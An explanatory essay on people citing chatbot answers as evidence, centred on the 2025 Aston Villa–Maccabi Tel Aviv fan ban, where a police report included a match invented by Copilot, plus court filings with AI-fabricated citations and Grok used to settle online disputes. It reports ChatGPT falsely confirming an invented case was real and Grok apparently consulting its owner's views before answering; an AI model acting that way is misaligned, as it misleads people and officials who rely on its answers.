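On November 6, 2025, the Birmingham football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv with no visiting fans in the ground. Birmingham's safety advisory group, which advises on safety at sports grounds, had told Villa to give them no tickets, as West Midlands Police had recommended. The decision caused an international row, and the Home Secretary ordered an inspection. Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, who reports on how well police forces work, gave his preliminary findings in a letter of January 14, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026). The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel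 Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of Parliament, followed in February and added some of the dates.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 1 | The force asks Dutch police about disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024 |
| October 7 | The force briefs the advisory group orally, with no serious inaccuracy |
| October 9 | The group's chair asks for a clearer rationale for the force's preference for no away fans |
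| October 10 | The commander in charge replies with a letter that contains several inaccuracies |
| October 16 | After another oral briefing, which doesn't repeat them, the group confirms its advice to exclude the fans |
| October 24 | The group considers the matter afresh, with a new written report from the force, and upholds the ban |

The written report for October 24 stated that Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham United on November 9, 2023. No such match took place. Someone at the force told the inspectors that the claim came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination".

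Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in that report, and the match is the only one he attributed to AI. Several of the others look like human exaggeration. The force wrote that the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told the inspectors they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 as the number they understood Paris had used for a different match. The force also wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into the river, but the Dutch police knew of only one person in a canal, a Maccabi supporter. It reported "several" injured officers, but there was only one, who had hearing loss.

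All seven of these other errors made the disorder, or the fans' part in it, look worse. If each had been equally likely to make things look better or worse, the chance of that would be about 1 in 128. The calculation is rough, since Cooke didn't claim to list every error and some may share a source, but it indicates that carelessness alone doesn't explain the errors.

Cooke's own explanation is confirmation bias about how the fans would behave. He found that the force had at first wanted to accommodate them, but changed its position after the meeting with the Dutch police and a review of official Dutch reports. It apparently didn't consult the police in other countries where Maccabi had played more recently. According to the Home Secretary's statement in Hansard (2026), the record of parliamentary debates, those matches, in Greece, Ukraine and Denmark, were more peaceful. Cooke found no evidence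 that antisemitism played any part in the recommendation. He also accepted that the match was high-risk, and the committee saw intelligence that some people in Birmingham had called for others to "arm themselves" against the visitors.

The match invented by AI can't have caused the original decision, because the group confirmed its advice on October 16 and neither inquiry found the match in any document except the one for October 24. It could have influenced the later decision to uphold the ban. Many accounts nevertheless present the AI error as the cause of the ban, including the headline of Harris's *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* (2026). Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) refers to invented crowd trouble that helped to justify the ban.

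However, AI may still have contributed to the original decision through claims other than the football match. The committee saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, and it reports that the letter of October 10 already included some information from an AI search. Cooke points out that the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban, even though the briefing on October 16 left them out.

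Copilot probably didn't prompt the force's preference for a ban. On October 9, the day before the letter, the chair was already asking the force to explain why it preferred to have no away fans. That isn't conclusive, because neither inquiry gives a date for the search and somebody could have run it earlier. Most likely, the force had come to favour a ban because of what it believed about Amsterdam, and Copilot supplied some of the material when others asked for reasons.

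Nobody can know whether the force would have reported Copilot's answer if it had described a peaceful match in London. But the force didn't call the Greek, Ukrainian or Danish police, so it wasn't looking very hard for evidence of that kind. The committee concluded that "evidence was selected partially in order to justify the ban", which is close to an accusation of rationalising. Cooke was milder about the force's one-sided public statements, which he attributed to carelessness rather than deliberate distortion. These views can be reconciled, because people can build a one-sided case without noticing.

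In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating the former chief constable, three other officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings, and that senior officers failed to check such an influential document. The watchdog notes that disciplinary proceedings may not follow. The IOPC said the October 24 briefing "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans", which fits the decision to uphold the ban but not the original one eight days earlier.

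### Invented cases in court

Courts are a good place to catch invented citations because lawyers support their arguments with earlier rulings, which their opponents can look up. Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions in cases where a party relied on material that an AI had made up. At the end of 2025 it held an estimated 712 decisions, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill (2026) reports that it listed 2,184 cases by October 10, 2026, including 1,492 American ones.

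The total tripled in under ten months, but it isn't an error rate. It leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed, and it would grow if more people used AI or if judges became more suspicious, even if the tools were improving. Other counts use other definitions. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), had reached 100 British cases by late October, including suspected ones. Bot Mutiny reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases this year with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems.

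Nadia Hicks (2026) describes the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. In 2023 a judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for filing a brief that cited many rulings ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered yes. This was Walton's question about evidence, but he had put it to the source he needed to check.

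Most of the cases in the database involve people who represent themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer. Professionals make the mistake too, and may sometimes hardly notice that they are using AI. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior prosecutor in England who cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI response to an internet search. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

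A Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, comes closest to pure rationalisation. The defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and points of law. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with AI without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Because the claims remained after their support was removed, it is hard to believe that they had ever depended on it.

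Lawyers are expected to start with a conclusion and look for support. This is tolerable because the other side has a reason to check, as the defendants in Delaware did. A false citation can do far more damage in a meeting where everyone defers to the person who cites it. The advisory group in Birmingham had nobody whose role was to check. Its members relied on the police for the facts, and the committee criticised them for not challenging an account of events in Amsterdam that were already on public record.

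### Judges who ask what a word means

Some judges have cited chatbots themselves. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, an American federal appeals judge, wrote a separate opinion in an insurance dispute that depended partly on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Dictionaries hadn't settled the question, and photographs of the work hadn't looked much like landscaping to him. He asked ChatGPT and a Google chatbot, and both answers supported the idea that it could be landscaping.

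Newsom does well on the opposite-answer test because he published the questions he asked and an answer that went against his first impression. The answer didn't affect the outcome, because the court resolved the case on another ground. In a later case, he asked three chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained" ten times each and described how much the replies varied. Most people who cite a chatbot don't say how many times they asked.

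He argues that courts often want the ordinary meaning of a word, and that language models have learned from an enormous amount of ordinary writing. The law professor Jonathan Choi objects that models' answers to legal questions can change when the prompt is reworded slightly, even if its meaning stays the same. Another problem is that post-training moves a model away from how people ordinarily write. A chatbot also doesn't show which uses of "landscaping" its answer is based on, whereas a search of a large collection of texts would list them for both sides to dispute.

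These objections seem decisive against letting a chatbot break a tie, because a slightly different prompt could reverse the result. They are weaker against using one as Newsom did, alongside dictionaries and with his questions published. A lawyer who thinks Newsom asked the wrong question can ask a better one and show the court the answer.

### Summoning a chatbot to an argument

On the social network X, users who disagree about a post often tag the chatbot Grok and ask whether the post is true. Grok replies in public, which is better in one respect than a screenshot of a private chat. Other users can see the question, and the person who asked can't hide an unwelcome answer. A screenshot might leave out an earlier message telling the chatbot which side to argue for.

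In other respects, Grok is poorly suited to settling disputes. Its owner has strong public views on many of the disputed subjects, and Willison saw one version look up those views before answering. Many of the posts also concern events a few minutes old, when there may be little reliable reporting for any chatbot to find.

People who argue "Grok says you're wrong" are assuming, perhaps without noticing, that Grok is reliable on that kind of question. They can't dismiss Grok as biased when its answer to a similar question later supports the other person, unless they can point to a relevant difference. Citing Grok's answers only when they support one's own view, and dismissing the rest, is a public form of selective adherence.

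### The comparison with a reference work

A defender of the practice could reply that people have always settled arguments with an encyclopedia or a dictionary. They often hoped it would prove them right, and nobody asked about their motives. They didn't know who wrote the entry or what evidence the writer had. On this view, citing a chatbot is no worse if it is now as accurate as an encyclopedia on most everyday questions.

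If an encyclopedia entry is accurate, it doesn't matter why someone looked it up. But a chatbot differs from an encyclopedia, which gives every reader the same entry, whatever they hope to find. A friend who doubts an encyclopedia citation can look it up in the same edition, but may get a different answer when asking the same chatbot the same question. Citing a chatbot's answer therefore tells the friend where a claim came from without giving them a good way to check it.

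Sharing a link to the full conversation lets readers confirm what the chatbot answered and see any leading questions. They still can't tell what the chatbot would have told somebody else, or what the user asked in other conversations.

The comparison with a reference work is stronger when the chatbot has found a source. The user can then open the source and cite that instead, just as a student who finds a book through a library catalogue cites the book. The police employee who asked Copilot about Maccabi's matches could have checked West Ham's published results for the supposed match between the two clubs, and would have found nothing to cite.

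Mentioning that a chatbot helped is still honest. Someone who says "I found this with Copilot" is warning the listener about a possible source of error, while someone who says "Copilot says so" is asking the listener to accept the claim because of its source. Both may be describing the same search, but only the second person is assuming that Copilot is reliable.

### Who is responsible for the claim

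"An AI hallucination" fairly describes how the West Ham match originated, but it doesn't explain how the match reached the advisory group. Someone typed the query, someone copied the result without checking it, and a senior officer put it in a report that, according to Cooke, the most senior level of the force approved. A check at any of these stages could have removed the error.

The force was also late to disclose that the claim came from Copilot. In December the chief constable told the committee that it came from "social media scraping". On January 6 he said that the force did not use AI, and that the error came from a Google search. He corrected this six days later. The committee accepted that he hadn't meant to mislead it, because the use of Copilot was unauthorised and nobody had told him about it before he gave evidence. Until the correction, though, nobody outside the force could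 ask what the employee had typed or whether Copilot had linked to a source.

Microsoft arguably shares some responsibility for a product that presents a false result as fact. This doesn't reduce what the force owed to the people it was excluding, because the force, unlike Microsoft, knew what the answer was for. As Ryan argued, the software itself can't be blamed.

It would be more serious for a person to hand over the decision itself. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reports that the watchdog is investigating a senior detective in Derbyshire over an allegation of using Copilot this way in criminal cases. If the allegation is true, suspects and victims who asked why a decision was made could have received reasons that no officer had relied on.

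### Duties to verify and disclose

Courts and police bodies have begun to write rules about this, mostly requiring people to verify AI output. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to one American state's court rules under which filings must verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". The second requirement is more demanding and would cover the Delaware brief. Lawyers can't meet either requirement just by switching to specialist software. The library cites a 2025 article in which legal research tools that look up real documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, although newer versions may well do better.

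The inspectorate's final report on the Maccabi affair came out in September. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) summarises its recommendations on AI. Chief constables should put strict quality checks on any intelligence product or risk assessment that AI helped to create. New guidance, due by the end of this year, should tell members of advisory groups to declare where they have used AI and to treat its output as always needing human verification. West Midlands Police has barred AI from similar intelligence work.

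The force would have caught the West Ham match if it had verified claims from software, and most of the seven other errors if it had also verified claims from people. But verification wouldn't have led anyone to call the police in Athens. A report can contain only true, verified statements and still leave out evidence against its conclusion.

A declaration that somebody used AI gives readers a reason to check the work more closely. It may also make them discount good work, which gives people a motive to hide their use of AI. A rule that depends on honesty is weakest against unauthorised use like the employee's. A declaration alone also gives readers little information, because an officer who used Copilot to correct spelling would make the same one as the officer who asked it for a statement that would win the highest sentence.

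Disclosing the prompts would distinguish those two officers and expose most leading questions. But prompts can contain medical details, police intelligence or a client's secrets. Lawyers and their clients have a particular reason to object, though their conversations with chatbots may be less private than they think. i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026) reports that a federal court in New York has ruled that the privilege protecting talks between lawyer and client does not cover conversations with chatbots.

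Forwarding the conversation is enough for a borrower and a spouse. When a decision excludes thousands of people from a public event, officials could reasonably be required to keep every prompt and reply and let a reviewer see them in confidence. The record would have to be complete, because someone who asked ten times could otherwise attach only the prompt that finally got a yes.
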